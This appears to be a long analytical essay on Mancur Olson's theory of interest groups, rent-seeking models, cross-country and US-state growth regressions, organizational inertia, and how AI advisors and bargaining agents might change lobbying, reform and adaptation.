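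When advocacy takes less effort, it is also weaker evidence of how strongly people feel. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers swamped by AI-customized job applications, and they expect some online platforms to charge for posts so that posting again signals real interest. A legislator who once took a thousand personal letters as proof of strong feeling might turn to signs that still take time or money, such as people travelling to a hearing or donations, which wealthy groups can more easily provide.

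### Opposition to wasteful rules

Gary Becker's 1983 model of pressure groups gives more reason to expect reform. In the model, taxpayers and subsidy recipients spend money on opposing political pressure. Taxpayers lose more than recipients gain, because taxes and subsidies lead people to make wasteful choices. The more wasteful a program is, the more taxpayers lose to provide the same benefit to recipients, and the harder they resist. A group's influence also depends on how well it controls free-riding compared with its opponents, so if both sides improve equally, the outcome may not change much.

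Becker's result assumes that losers respond to what they lose. The US sugar program costs consumers more than it gives producers, but it survives. AI advice could make the assumption more realistic by showing people what they are paying. They would still have to turn that knowledge into pressure, and a household that loses $30 has almost as little reason to do so as before. The model seems more promising for rules whose costs fall on other organized groups. A confectionery company that buys sugar by the ton has plenty of reason to act on better figures.

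Becker also did not count money spent on pressure as a social cost, so a reform won after years of lobbying on both sides has a lower cost in his model than in Tullock's.

### When rent-seeking feeds on itself

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argue in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (1993) that rent-seeking can become relatively more attractive as more people do it. In their model, people can produce for the market, do subsistence work whose output nobody can take, or live by taking from market producers.

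Suppose a market producer makes $100, a subsistence worker makes $40, and each rent-seeker can take up to $60. With one rent-seeker for every ten producers, a producer keeps $94, and most people would rather produce. With four for every five, a producer keeps only $52 while a rent-seeker gets $60, so more people switch to rent-seeking until everyone earns $40. The same economy can therefore settle in a rich state or a poor one, depending on whether it starts with fewer or more than two rent-seekers for every three producers.

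If rent-seekers could take only $30, nobody would choose rent-seeking over subsistence work, and the poor state could not occur. An AI advisor that raised this amount to $60 would make the poor state possible, and raising it above $100 would make the poor state unavoidable. But AI also helps producers. If it let a producer make $200 while a rent-seeker could still take only $60, it would take more than two rent-seekers per producer to tip the economy into the poor state. The outcome depends on which activity AI improves more, and on whether a government can keep the number of rent-seekers below the tipping point in the meantime.

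Murphy and colleagues thought that rent-seeking by officials hurt innovators most, because a new business has no lobby and still needs permits that an established one already holds. An AI advisor that guided newcomers through the permit process would reduce this disadvantage. It would help less when an official was withholding a permit to get a bribe.

In a companion paper on talent, Murphy and colleagues argue that able people choose work that lets them apply their ability on the largest scale. They found that countries with a higher proportion of engineering students grew faster, while those with a higher proportion of law students grew more slowly. If AI lets one gifted lobbyist handle fifty clients, lobbying will attract more gifted people. If it makes an average lobbyist nearly as good as a gifted one, some gifted people may go into engineering instead.

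### Obsolete skills and insecure rulers

In a 1996 model by Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, people invest in skills that are useful only with a particular technology. They then vote on whether to allow a better technology that would make the economy richer but make those skills worthless. When enough voters depend on the old technology, they block the new one, and the economy can stagnate for a long time before a generation with less invested in the old technology lets growth resume.

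These voters understand what the new technology would do, so explaining its benefits to them changes no votes. They oppose it because their skills don't transfer. AI could weaken the opposition by making it quick and cheap to learn a new trade, though this use is closer to teaching than to policy advice. It could also strengthen the opposition if the new technology is AI itself and many voters expect it to replace them.

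In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 model, rulers may block change because it threatens their own position. Suppose staying in office is worth 100 to a ruler and a railway would add 5 in revenue. The railway would also create rich merchants and make it easier for opponents to organize. If that raised the chance of being overthrown by 10 percentage points, the ruler would expect to lose 10 and would block the railway. A very secure ruler, whose risk rose by only 1 point, would allow it. A ruler with strong competitors would also allow it, because holding the country back might lead to losing office. Rulers between these two cases, with a strong position that change could undermine, have the most reason to block it.

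This assumes that nobody can credibly promise to look after the ruler once power has changed hands. If so, an honest AI advisor that accurately forecasts the political risk could dissuade a ruler from a reform that would be good for the country. Gorbachev, for example, lost both his office and the Soviet Union, and a reliable forecast in 1985 might have stopped him from starting his reforms.

In this model, a ruler who is secure in power has less reason to block railways or new industries. If AI surveillance made a nervous ruler secure, the economy might therefore become more adaptable while the government became harder to replace.

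### Employees who lobby their managers

Contests also take place inside organizations. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists promotion tournaments and influence activities as examples, alongside litigation and military conflict. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed influence activities in the 1980s. Managers have to listen to employees because they need information that employees have. But employees also care about who gets the promotion or the budget, so they spend working time making their case and may slant what they report.

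Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a company can do better by listening less to its employees. It might promote people by seniority, restrict access to the decision-maker, or narrow the pay gap between jobs so that employees have less reason to lobby for the better-paid ones. Some of the rigidity that outsiders call sclerosis could therefore be a sensible protection against internal lobbying.

Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write a persuasive budget request from a day to an hour. As in the lobbying contest, departments will write more and longer requests, and none will gain on the others. A manager who can't tell which requests are sound may give up and award each department last year's budget plus 2 percent. AI advice for the staff would then make the company more rigid, even though nobody set out to protect anything. The manager's own AI advisor could have the opposite effect if it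 checked the requests against sales or case records, because a manager who can recognize slanted claims has less need for a fixed formula. This argument assumes that managers depend for their information on people with a stake in the outcome.

### Bargaining through AI agents

AI agents negotiate and act for their users as well as advising them. In a thesis for a program at the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs, the costs of finding the right people, agreeing on terms and enforcing a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if such costs were low enough, a polluter and its neighbors could settle their conflict without a regulator.

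Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to politics in a personal essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions. The 10,000 residents affected could never have organized themselves, but their AI agents instantly form a coalition and name the sum for which they would accept the pollution. He also imagines agents speaking for the people who lose when homeowners block new housing, such as future tenants who don't know what they are missing. If this worked, it would remove the imbalance between small and large groups on which Olson's theory rests.

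But easier bargaining does not remove the incentive to hold out. Suppose a developer would pay up to $2 million for a change that needs the consent of a hundred homeowners, each of whom would be satisfied with $10,000. A deal at $1 million would leave everyone better off. But once 99 owners have signed for $10,000 each, the last can demand up to $1,010,000, so every owner wants to sign last. Faster communication doesn't help, because each owner still has a veto.

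Krier anticipates the problem and proposes a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters a minimum price, and software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, but that is true only if other people's answers set the price. If the offer has to satisfy the most demanding member, an owner who enters $15,000 when $10,000 would do raises everyone's payment to $15,000, and the developer still accepts. A binding majority vote would solve this, but it might force some owners to accept a deal that made them worse off. If the club is voluntary, an owner who hopes to hold out can decline to join.

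Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim, so that naming an absurd one becomes expensive. He would also make a coalition that vetoes a project compensate everyone who loses by the veto. Both could work, but a legislature would have to impose them over the objections of people who can now veto projects for free, which would put the reformers back in a lobbying contest.

Agents could also make holding out easier. Shahidi and colleagues note that people settle partly because negotiating takes up their time, whereas an agent needs only computing power and can keep many negotiations going for months. A homeowner's agent can wait at almost no cost while the developer pays interest on the land. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that AI agents could make markets more efficient or lead to "merely rent-redistributive outcomes", depending on how people design the agents and the rules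 they work under. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog worried that a world of contracts for everything would favor whoever had the better agent, probably the rich. Krier suggests public vouchers for agents and expects the price of good agents to fall quickly.

Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, inspired partly by Krier, in which AI agents introduce people to one another, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. The experiment can show whether agents find deals that people would have missed. It is less informative about holding out, because the stakes are too small for anyone to gain much by refusing a deal.

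Even a deal with no holdouts may fail if one party is the government. Krier cites Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot reliably promise not to misuse it later, because no outside body can enforce a contract against the state. Sugar producers might therefore distrust an offer to buy them out. The legislature would also have to trust the producers not to lobby for new import limits, and other industries would have seen that they could be paid to give up harmful rules. Krier proposes public records of every deal and automated audits of officials. These would make breaking a promise more embarrassing, which might be enough to deter this where voters are paying attention.

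## Statistical tests of Olson's theory across countries and US states

Economists have tested Olson's theory mostly by checking whether places with more interest groups, or with longer stable histories, grow more slowly. If AI advisors make organizing easier, more groups would probably enter politics, which is less worrying if the extra groups do little harm.

Most of the tests are regressions, which estimate how growth differs between places with many interest groups and places with few, after allowing for other measured differences such as income or schooling. A regression shows a correlation, so to show that groups cause slow growth, a researcher also has to rule out that slow growth causes groups to form, or that something unmeasured causes both.

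### Older and younger US states

Olson ran regressions on the American states, which share a currency and a federal government and so differ in fewer other ways than countries do. His proxies for the strength of interest groups were the years since statehood and the share of workers in unions. Heckelman reports that older states had higher union membership rates, and that both age and union membership were associated with slower income growth. According to *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* (McLaughlin and Wong, 2024), the link between age and growth held for both total income and income per person, from 1946 to 1978 and from 1965 to 1978.

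Olson counted the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, because he thought defeat and Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. Virginia joined the union in 1788, but by this measure it is about as old as Nebraska, which joined in 1867. The choice helps the theory, since the South grew quickly after the Second World War. Rosser notes that Olson still found a strong negative relationship between age and growth when he excluded the Confederate states, so the choice does not produce the whole result. Olson had to bring in other factors, such as transportation, to explain the South itself.

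Catch-up growth is a rival explanation. A poor state can copy richer states' methods, and its low wages attract investment, so it tends to grow faster whatever its interest groups do. Older states also had older industries. A steel town can decline because demand for its steel falls, although Olson could answer that organized groups often keep workers and money in such industries for too long.

Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, repeated the test with data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also had relatively large governments, although Olson's theory might predict small ones. The results supported Olson only in the version of the test that attributed all migration between states to the forces he described. People who move from Ohio to Arizona add to Arizona's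 growth whether they leave because a union or licensing board keeps newcomers out of good jobs or because they want warm winters, but only the first reason is evidence for Olson. Oates and Wallis thought it very hard to tell the two kinds of migration apart.

### Better measures of influence

Age and union membership are crude measures of lobbying because they miss trade associations, professional bodies and well-connected individual companies. Gray and Lowery (1988), in *Interest Group Politics and Economic Growth in the U.S. States*, objected that Olson's tests skipped the long chain of causes in his theory and compared states at a single point in time, although the theory is about change. They built a fuller model with new measures of group influence, tested it on the late 1970s and early 1980s, and found effects quite different from those Olson expected.

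Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen replied that this model exaggerated the importance of group size and left out crucial outside influences on state economies. In those years, for example, high oil prices helped Texas and hurt Michigan, regardless of their lobbies. Gray and Lowery defended their choices in the same exchange, *How Much Do Interest Groups Influence State Economic Growth?* (Brace, Cohen and colleagues, 1989). With only fifty states to compare, adding or dropping a few variables can change the answer, and neither side had other states on which to test its claims.

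Later researchers tried to measure interest groups' power directly. Two political scientists, Clive Thomas and Ronald Hrebenar, rated the strength of each state's interest groups on a five-category scale from subordinate to dominant. Dincer (2012), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Growth in the United States*, compared these ratings with growth in the 48 contiguous states. Where groups were dominant, median income grew almost 12 percentage points less over a decade. For example, a median income of $60,000 that would otherwise have risen 30 percent, to $78,000, would rise only 18 percent, to about $71,000. This is a large effect, roughly one percentage point of growth each year. But interest groups may be dominant because a state depends on one industry. A coal state whose mine owners dominate its politics will grow slowly when coal declines, even if the owners never seek favors from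 the government.

The relationship may also change direction as interest groups grow. Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups*, returned to union membership as the measure, using data on 48 states from 1975 to 2004. In the long run, higher membership was associated with faster economic growth when membership was below 15.8 percent of employees, and with slower growth above that level. The full effect took about eight years to appear. A straight line fitted to such data could slope up or down, depending on how many states lay on each side of the peak, which might explain some of the conflicting results. The peak may be specific to unions, which bargain over wages as well as lobby.

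### State age and the volume of regulation

McLaughlin and Wong ran the most recent test, which uses state age differently. They counted how often the words "shall," "must," "may not," "required" and "prohibited" appear in each state's statutes and regulations. The average state had about 276,000 such restrictions, and the totals ranged from 98,000 to 890,000.

A state in trouble may cut its rules to revive its economy, so a simple comparison of restrictions with growth would be misleading. McLaughlin and Wong instead used each state's age to predict how many restrictions it would have, then compared growth with the predicted number. This avoids that problem because a bad year cannot change the date on which a state joined the union. From 77 observations of 48 states, they estimated that 10 percent more restrictions reduce a state's annual growth by 0.37 percentage points. In a state with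 a $500 billion economy, that would be $1.85 billion of output lost in the first year.

The method works only if a state's age affects its growth through regulation alone. Olson's own theory suggests other ways, since unions and cartels can slow an economy without any new law. Migration can also link a state's age to its growth. McLaughlin and Wong studied total output partly so that their estimate would capture the effect of people avoiding heavily regulated states, but it will also capture the effect of people moving for sunshine or cheap land.

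The estimate also looks too big. It implies that the least regulated state would grow about 8 percentage points a year faster than the most regulated one if they were otherwise alike, but the gap between the fastest and slowest growth anywhere in the data was only 7 points. The first step is more believable than the second, because older states do have more restrictions, as Olson would have expected. However, the count doesn't show how many of those restrictions protect incumbents.

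Evidence from a deliberate cut in regulation would be more useful to reformers. British Columbia removed just over a third of its regulations in three years, and McLaughlin and Bentley Coffey estimated in 2021 that this raised the province's growth by 1.4 percentage points. They compared its actual growth with a statistical estimate of its growth without the reform. The result is reliable only if nothing else happened in the province at the time that would have changed its growth. The reform does suggest that governments can cut regulations quickly without a war or a revolution, which would have to be true for AI advice to help reformers much.

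### Germany, Japan and Britain after the war

Olson's most famous evidence was the postwar growth of West Germany and Japan, which he credited to the destruction of their old interest groups. Both grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1950s, while Britain grew by less than 3 percent.

Catch-up growth explains much of the same pattern. In 1950, output per person in West Germany was little more than half of Britain's, and in Japan it was less than a third. Both countries had skilled workers and engineers who could rebuild factories quickly, American technology to copy, and many farm workers who could move to better-paid jobs. By the early 1970s they had roughly drawn level with Britain, and their growth slowed. This slowdown fits both explanations, because the gap had closed and new interest groups had had nearly thirty years to form.

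The longer history fits Olson's theory somewhat better. Rosser recounts that Olson dated Britain's relative decline from the middle of the nineteenth century, when Germany and the United States were gaining on it. Catch-up growth alone cannot explain why the United States then overtook Britain. But the United States also had far more land and a much bigger home market, so interest groups are only one possible reason.

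Economic conditions may also have shaped the groups. *Institutions and Economic Growth* (1997), a comparison of West Germany, Sweden and Britain between 1945 and 1955, argues that changing markets and politics helped determine each country's institutions. An employer with plenty of orders can afford generous terms, and a union that expects its members' pay to rise has less reason to fight over new machinery. Cooperative unions could therefore be partly a result of growth.

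Rosser notes that Olson largely avoided the awkward case of Thatcher's Britain in his later work, but thinks it probably helped make him more optimistic about democracy. The British case should also make people more hopeful about AI advisors. If groups lost their power only through defeat in war, advice on how to repeal their privileges would be of little use.

### Counts of groups in many countries

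The most direct international tests use counts of interest groups. *Special-Interest Groups and Growth* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2011) found that countries with more groups grew more slowly, based on 169 observations of 86 countries at two points in time. Countries with more groups added buildings and machines more slowly, and their productivity, or what they got out of the resources they already had, also grew more slowly. The productivity result fits implication 7, on the delay of new technology, especially well.

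*The political economy of investment* (Coates, Heckelman and Wilson, 2010) used data from 126 countries over three periods and found that countries with more interest groups invested less. The link was stronger in the developed countries of the OECD than elsewhere. It also tended to be stronger in democracies, though this depended on how strictly democracy was defined. If the relationship is causal, a wave of new interest groups would reduce investment most in rich countries, which are also well placed to adopt AI early.

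Countries with more interest groups also tend to have steadier growth. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007) found this across 108 countries in *Special-Interest Groups and Volatility*. Heckelman and Wilson (2014) found it again with a different statistical method in *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth*, and suggested that interest groups may be one reason democracies are stable. An economy that grows 2 percent every year has the same average growth as one that alternates between 6 percent growth and a 2 percent slump, but most people would prefer to live in the steady one.

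Interest groups could steady an economy by blocking change, since they would slow reckless laws as well as good reforms. Industrial diversity could also explain both the groups and the stability, because a country with many different industries will have many trade associations and will suffer less when any one industry has a bad year. Under either explanation, a stable economy is not proof of sclerosis.

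Kim and Kim (2011), in *Interest Groups, Public Expenditure, and Economic Growth*, measured interest-group pressure instead of counting groups. They used World Economic Forum scores from 1 to 7, where a higher score means a government sets economic policy more independently of interest groups. From data on 53 countries, they concluded that public spending helps growth where interest groups are inactive and harms it where they are active.

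The second half of that conclusion is weak. In the estimates, government spending begins to harm growth only where the score falls below about 2.2, and the average score was 3.4. Even at the lowest score in the data, 2.06, raising government spending by one percentage point of national income would lower growth by less than 0.03 points. The growth figures also cover a single year, 1998–1999, in which a currency crisis or a good harvest could outweigh any effect of lobbying. The results fit the idea that governments spend money less productively under pressure, but they provide little evidence that the spending does net harm.

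### Whether groups accumulate at all

Most of these tests measure how existing groups affect growth. Heckelman found that only a handful of studies had directly tested Olson's implication 2, that stable societies accumulate more groups over time. This gap makes the tests less useful for questions about AI, because AI's most likely effect on Olson's process is to change how fast groups form.

Figures for the American states give Olson's theory some support. Holyoke (2019), in *Why we should blame elected officials, not interest groups*, counted 48,116 organized interests in 2006 and 57,001 in 2015, a rise of 18 percent. But the number rose by 66 percent in Delaware, hardly changed in Kentucky or Hawaii, and fell by 58 percent in Wyoming. All four states were stable throughout, so stability can't explain the differences between them. States with bigger economies generally have more groups,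 but the number levels off as the field gets crowded.

In *A Critique of Mancur Olson's "Rise and Decline of Nations"*, Van Waarden and Unger drew on studies of business associations to argue that the number of associations does not keep rising, because associations merge. They also argued that associations usually have less political influence overall when there are more of them. Ten rival associations for one industry may contradict each other in front of a minister, while a single association can speak for the whole industry and threaten to withdraw its cooperation.

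*Interest Associations and Economic Growth* (Unger and van Waarden, 1999) points out that Olson never explicitly claimed that more groups are worse, though his argument implies it. He thought small groups organize more easily than large ones, so adding groups should leave politics at least as lopsided as before. That inference might fail if AI mostly helped large, scattered interests to organize. The number of groups would then rise while the imbalance between them shrank, and a regression that only counted groups would measure this as more sclerosis.

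Holyoke and Jeff Cummins found that the effect of interest groups on state budgets depended on party competition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of groups went with 4 to 8 percent more public spending in states where one party faced no serious competition, but about 4 percent less where the parties were closely matched. Holyoke suggests that a dominant party can safely reward its allies, while competing parties want to look careful with money. Higher spending isn't necessarily a sign of sclerosis, since a state may borrow to build a useful railway. But the finding implies that extra lobbying is more dangerous where voters have no realistic alternative to the party in power.

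### What the reviews conclude

Of the 28 statistical studies tallied in Heckelman's 2007 review, 16 supported Olson's theory, 5 gave mixed results and 7 gave no support. Heckelman found about as much support in case studies as in regressions, and no sign that support differed between economists and political scientists or between Americans and Europeans.

The tally gives the theory some support, but it gives careless and careful studies equal weight. The studies also overlap. If ten researchers test Olson's theory on the same American states over the same decades, and the South and West grew for some other reason, all ten may make the same mistake. McLaughlin and Wong add that the studies in the tally show only correlations.

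Slow growth can lead people to organize. When a region's textile mills start to close, workers and owners have a new reason to form an association and demand import limits. Researchers counting groups ten years later would find an active lobby and a weak economy, even though the decline came first. Wealth causes a similar problem, because rich countries can support more associations and tend to grow more slowly than countries that are catching up. Researchers can control for initial income and test whether earlier counts of groups predict later growth. This helps, but a lobby that formed because its members expected the decline would still appear to have caused it.

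In *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, Hager (2020) went beyond a tally by running a meta-regression, which uses earlier results as data to test whether features of the studies explain why they disagree. Hager analyzed both whole studies and individual regression results, and concluded that the theory may be too broad and complex for such methods to capture. In Hager's view, a proper test would also have to examine the institutions through which groups act. *Lobbying and Macroeconomic Development* (Hager 2023) sorts the case studies and regressions to see how researchers have quantified Olson's concepts.

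If Hager is right, the regressions favorable to Olson's theory and the unfavorable ones are both somewhat weaker evidence. Given the balance of 16 studies to 7, I still think it more likely than not that organized groups slow growth on average.

 The size of the effect is much less certain, and any forecast about AI would depend on it.

### If AI doubled the number of groups

Suppose cheap advice doubled the number of active interest groups in a country or state. The existing estimates would give very different forecasts.

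| Estimate | What a doubling would imply | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, groups and growth | Slower growth of capital and productivity | New groups behave like existing ones |
| Heckelman and Wilson, groups and stability | Smaller booms and slumps | The groups themselves cause the stability |
| McLaughlin and Wong, restrictions and growth | Annual growth about 2.6 points lower | Twice as many groups produce twice as many restrictions |
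| Cole, union membership | Faster growth in a state that goes from 6 to 12 percent, slower in one that goes from 16 to 32 | Other groups affect growth as unions do |
| Dincer, strength of groups | No change unless groups become more powerful | The strength ratings capture real power |
| Holyoke, groups and state budgets | More spending under one-party rule, less where parties compete | The pattern holds for much larger increases |

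A drop of 2.6 points is more than the average state's growth rate of 2.4 percent, so a typical state economy would shrink. That forecast is hard to believe. It comes from applying an estimate based on modest differences in regulation to a change far larger than most states have seen, and from assuming that the number of rules grows as fast as the number of lobbies.

These data also can't show what would happen if the number of groups doubled in two years, because the changes they record were slower. Legislators might be overwhelmed, or they might start ignoring most of the new arrivals. The differences between countries mostly built up over generations, while legislators, courts and rival groups adjusted to one another. Even in Cole's estimate, which follows states over time, the full effect takes about eight years.

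AI advisors would also make the number of groups a less reliable measure of their strength. In the past, a group listed in a directory had usually found members, collected dues and hired somebody, so its existence was a sign of some strength. With an AI advisor, one person could run a convincing association. In the entry model, lower entry costs can double the number of groups without raising their total spending. A count could also understate group strength, because it would not change if the sugar producers' existing association used AI to become twice as effective.

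AI will make growth harder to interpret. If it adds one percentage point to a country's growth by making firms more productive, and new lobbies take away half a point, the economy will still grow faster than before, and the damage will be easy to miss. Researchers could better separate these effects by comparing industries that use AI to a similar extent in their ordinary work but differ in how many new groups have formed around them. They would also need to record what those groups asked for, since a count alone would not distinguish associations that want a licensing rule repealed from those that want it extended.

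## Studies of why organizations resist change

Some organizations become rigid even though nobody in them has a privilege to protect, and an AI advisor that exposed a lobby would not reduce this kind of rigidity.

### Inertia as a result of selection

Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the theory of structural inertia in 1984. In their theory, customers, investors and courts expect an organization to be reliable, doing the same work to the same standard each time, and accountable, able to show how it reached a decision. A bank can be both by handling every loan application in the same way, but the stable routines this requires make the bank hard to change. Unreliable organizations fail more often, so the survivors tend to be those with stable routines, even if no manager chose rigidity. Hannan concludes that whole populations of organizations change largely through selection, as some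 fail and others replace them.

The theory applies to an organization's core: its mission, form of authority, basic technology and general marketing strategy. In the version that Kelly and Amburgey (1991) diagram, age and size both make routines more standardized, which adds to inertia and makes attempts at core change rarer. An organization that does change its core becomes more likely to fail because, much like a new organization, it has to learn new routines and earn trust.

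One change also sets off others. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll model an organization as units whose rules depend on one another, so that a new rule in one unit puts others in violation until they adjust. After General Motors adopted its decentralized structure in 1920, it had to rework product policy, coordination and financial policy to match. A company misses opportunities while it reorganizes, so change is more dangerous when there are more connections between units and each unit takes longer to adjust.

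Suppose a ministry changes how it approves payments, and ten offices each need three months to adapt, for a total of 30 office-months. AI advisors that drafted the new procedures might cut this to one month per office, or 10 office-months. But if the ministry also used AI to link its systems more closely, so that the same change affected 30 offices, the total would again be 30 office-months.

Later formal versions of the theory add that people underestimate the cost of reorganizing when they can't see how units depend on one another. The worse their foresight, the more strongly selection favors organizations that stay as they are. An AI advisor that traced these dependencies in advance would weaken one cause of inertia. It might also lead managers to abandon some reforms by showing them the full cost, although a few of those reforms would have been mistakes.

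### Tests on newspapers and credit unions

The histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years support the theory that change is dangerous for organizations. A major change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of closing, but the extra risk declined over time. A major change also made another of the same type more likely, so organizations can get into a habit of changing as well as of staying the same.

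Hannan and colleagues say that research generally supports the theory's basic insights, but several well-known studies found that organizations that changed were no more likely to fail. Heather Haveman's 1992 study of California savings and loan associations even found that, after new laws and technology disrupted the industry, some moves into new markets improved the associations' chances of survival.

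Part of the disagreement may come from combining the disruption of changing with the benefit or harm of the new position. Suppose a change raises the yearly risk of failure by 5 percentage points for two years, then keeps it 3 points below its original level. The reduction will roughly offset the earlier increase after another three or four years. Researchers who followed the organization for only two years would therefore conclude that the change was dangerous, even though ten years of data would show it was wise. Organizations already in trouble are also more likely to try something drastic, which can make change look more dangerous than it is. An AI advisor could help by shortening the disruption and by steering managers away from changes that would never produce a net benefit.

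Findings on age conflict more directly. If routines make an organization reliable, older organizations should fail less, and many early studies found that new ones failed most. But new organizations are usually small, and small ones fail often at any age. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Hannan accounted for size in a 1994 study of credit unions in New York City from 1914 to 1990, and found that older credit unions were more likely to fail than younger ones. Goddard, McKillop and Wilson (2008), in *Consolidation in the US Credit Union Sector*, found that size was still protective between 2001 and 2006, when larger and more profitable credit unions were less likely to disappear.

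Barron and colleagues considered two reasons why age might harm an organization. The organization may still suit the conditions it was founded in, like a credit union whose members all worked at a factory that has since shrunk. Or it may have accumulated precedents and bargains between departments that now hinder it, which is close to Olson's account of nations. An AI advisor could tell the credit union's board that the factory's workforce was shrinking and suggest where else to find members. Precedents and bargains are harder to deal with because somebody has to break them.

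### Failing to see the change

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark studied companies that missed a change in their industry. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected sales and research costs for every product development project between 1962 and 1986 in photolithographic aligners, the machines that position the patterns used to print circuits on silicon wafers. The industry went through four design changes that kept most of the basic technology but altered how the parts worked together, and each time a newcomer took the lead.

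A company called Kasper made about half of all contact aligners, which press the pattern against the wafer. In 1973 it modified its machine to hold the two slightly apart, which reduces damage but requires a much more accurate mechanism for setting the gap. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, because such errors had caused most problems with its older machines. Its engineers examined a rival machine from Canon and called it "merely a copy". They judged it by criteria suited to contact aligners, under which Canon's redesigned gap mechanism didn't matter. Canon eventually made 67 percent of the sales of the new type and Kasper 8 percent.

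Henderson and Clark argue that a company's knowledge of how parts fit together becomes embedded in its habits: who talks to whom, which information people ignore and which solutions they try first. These habits save time while the design is stable. When the design changes, engineers keep having the same conversations even though they now need to discuss different things.

An AI advisor might have helped Kasper by comparing the complaints with the customers' processing records and finding that the gap was at fault. Perkin-Elmer, a later leader, correctly forecast how the individual parts of a rival technology would improve but missed how the improvements would combine, a forecasting problem that AI might solve. But an advisor trained mainly on a company's own reports could learn to ignore the same things its engineers ignore. Some relevant knowledge may not be in any report. When one carmaker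 switched to a thinner steel, its engine hoods vibrated in tests, and the engineers discovered that nobody knew why their old design methods had worked.

GCA, the company that took the lead from Perkin-Elmer, also began by calling the machine of a rival, Nikon, a copy. Even after it recognized the threat, GCA could not build a competitive machine, because it had organized its engineers by component and few of them were responsible for how the components interacted. Its share of sales fell from 55 percent in one generation of machines to 12 percent in the next. An AI advisor could have proposed a new structure for the engineering department, but GCA would still have had to reorganize while Nikon was selling machines.

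### Keeping the old beliefs

Polaroid anticipated digital photography and invested in it early. It had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992 but did not sell one until 1996, when it already had many competitors, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses Polaroid to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt. The central belief was that cameras are like razors and film is like blades, so the profit comes from the film. An interviewee from the study, quoted in Michael Davies's MIT lecture slides *Technology & Strategy*, said that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning the film. A digital camera uses no film, so to managers who held this belief it looked like a poor business however good the camera was.

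Polaroid had hired people with experience in electronics, and some of them rightly argued against its film-based business model. Senior managers had built a successful company on that model and were not persuaded. An AI advisor might have been more persuasive if it had a public record of accurate forecasts. It could also have shown what would have to be true for film to remain profitable, such as how many prints people would have to make in ten years. But managers usually choose what to ask. If they had asked how to make digital cameras that sold more film, a helpful AI advisor might have answered well without questioning the film-based model.

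Kodak is the more famous example. Vinokurova (2023) notes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* that most accounts blame its failure on inertia, portraying a company that underestimated the shift to digital and invested too little. Such accounts can be too harsh, because in 1990 nobody could be sure when digital pictures would become cheap and sharp enough to replace film, which was still very profitable. An honest forecast might have given a fifteen-year range, and managers could have used the latest date to justify waiting.

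The belief that old products will remain profitable is also convenient for people whose careers depend on those products. In *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, from the Tuck School of Business, Gavetti compares Polaroid and Kodak with hospital systems facing a shift toward payment for keeping people healthy. A hospital executive who doubts that the new payment system will work may be reasoning badly, or may have a motive to doubt it because they are paid by the number of operations. If the executive changes course when shown better evidence, the obstacle was belief rather than pay.

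### Having a reason to refuse

A company can fully understand a new technology and still earn more by not adopting it. Suppose its old product earns $60 million a year, and a new one would earn $100 million a year, cost the equivalent of $50 million a year to develop, and end sales of the old one. An outsider would gain $50 million a year by developing the new product, but the incumbent would be $10 million a year worse off because it would lose its existing income. An advisor who assessed this accurately would recommend that the incumbent not develop it.

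The advice changes if an outsider is about to enter. The incumbent will then lose the $60 million whatever it does, so it should try to launch the new product first. An AI advisor that correctly predicted a rival's entry could therefore persuade a selfish company to change. If no rival could enter, as in a protected monopoly, the advisor could not give this warning.

Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, studied the aligner industry again to separate weak incentives from poor ability. Henderson argued that tests of incentives alone can mislead if inertia also matters, and found that both mattered. Established companies spent more than newcomers on small improvements and got less from their spending on radical ones. In the earlier study, the established company had in nearly every case invested heavily in the next generation of machines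 and then sold few of them. Refusal to change does not seem to have been the main problem in this industry, though a division head whose job is at risk may still resist a change that would benefit the company.

### AI in old and new factories

The most detailed evidence on AI and the age of organizations comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask plant managers about AI in production scheduling, quality control, maintenance and similar tasks. About 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. Older plants used somewhat less, but the difference was statistically clear only when the researchers controlled for many other factors.

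Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity, after allowing for size, equipment, management and other differences. McElheran and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing plants whose managers did and did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. They estimated a loss of about 44 percent for the small group of plants whose use of AI depended on having that expertise. This estimate is probably fragile, because plants without the barrier used only about 8 percent more AI, so any other small difference between the two groups would be greatly magnified. A separate comparison, which followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, showed a loss of around 2 percent.

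Plants at least 25 years old lost much more, 68 percent of their productivity by the method that gave the 44 percent figure, and they account for most or all of the overall decline. The absolute numbers require the same caution, but the firm-level data show the same pattern, with a gain for the youngest firms that shrinks or becomes a loss with age.

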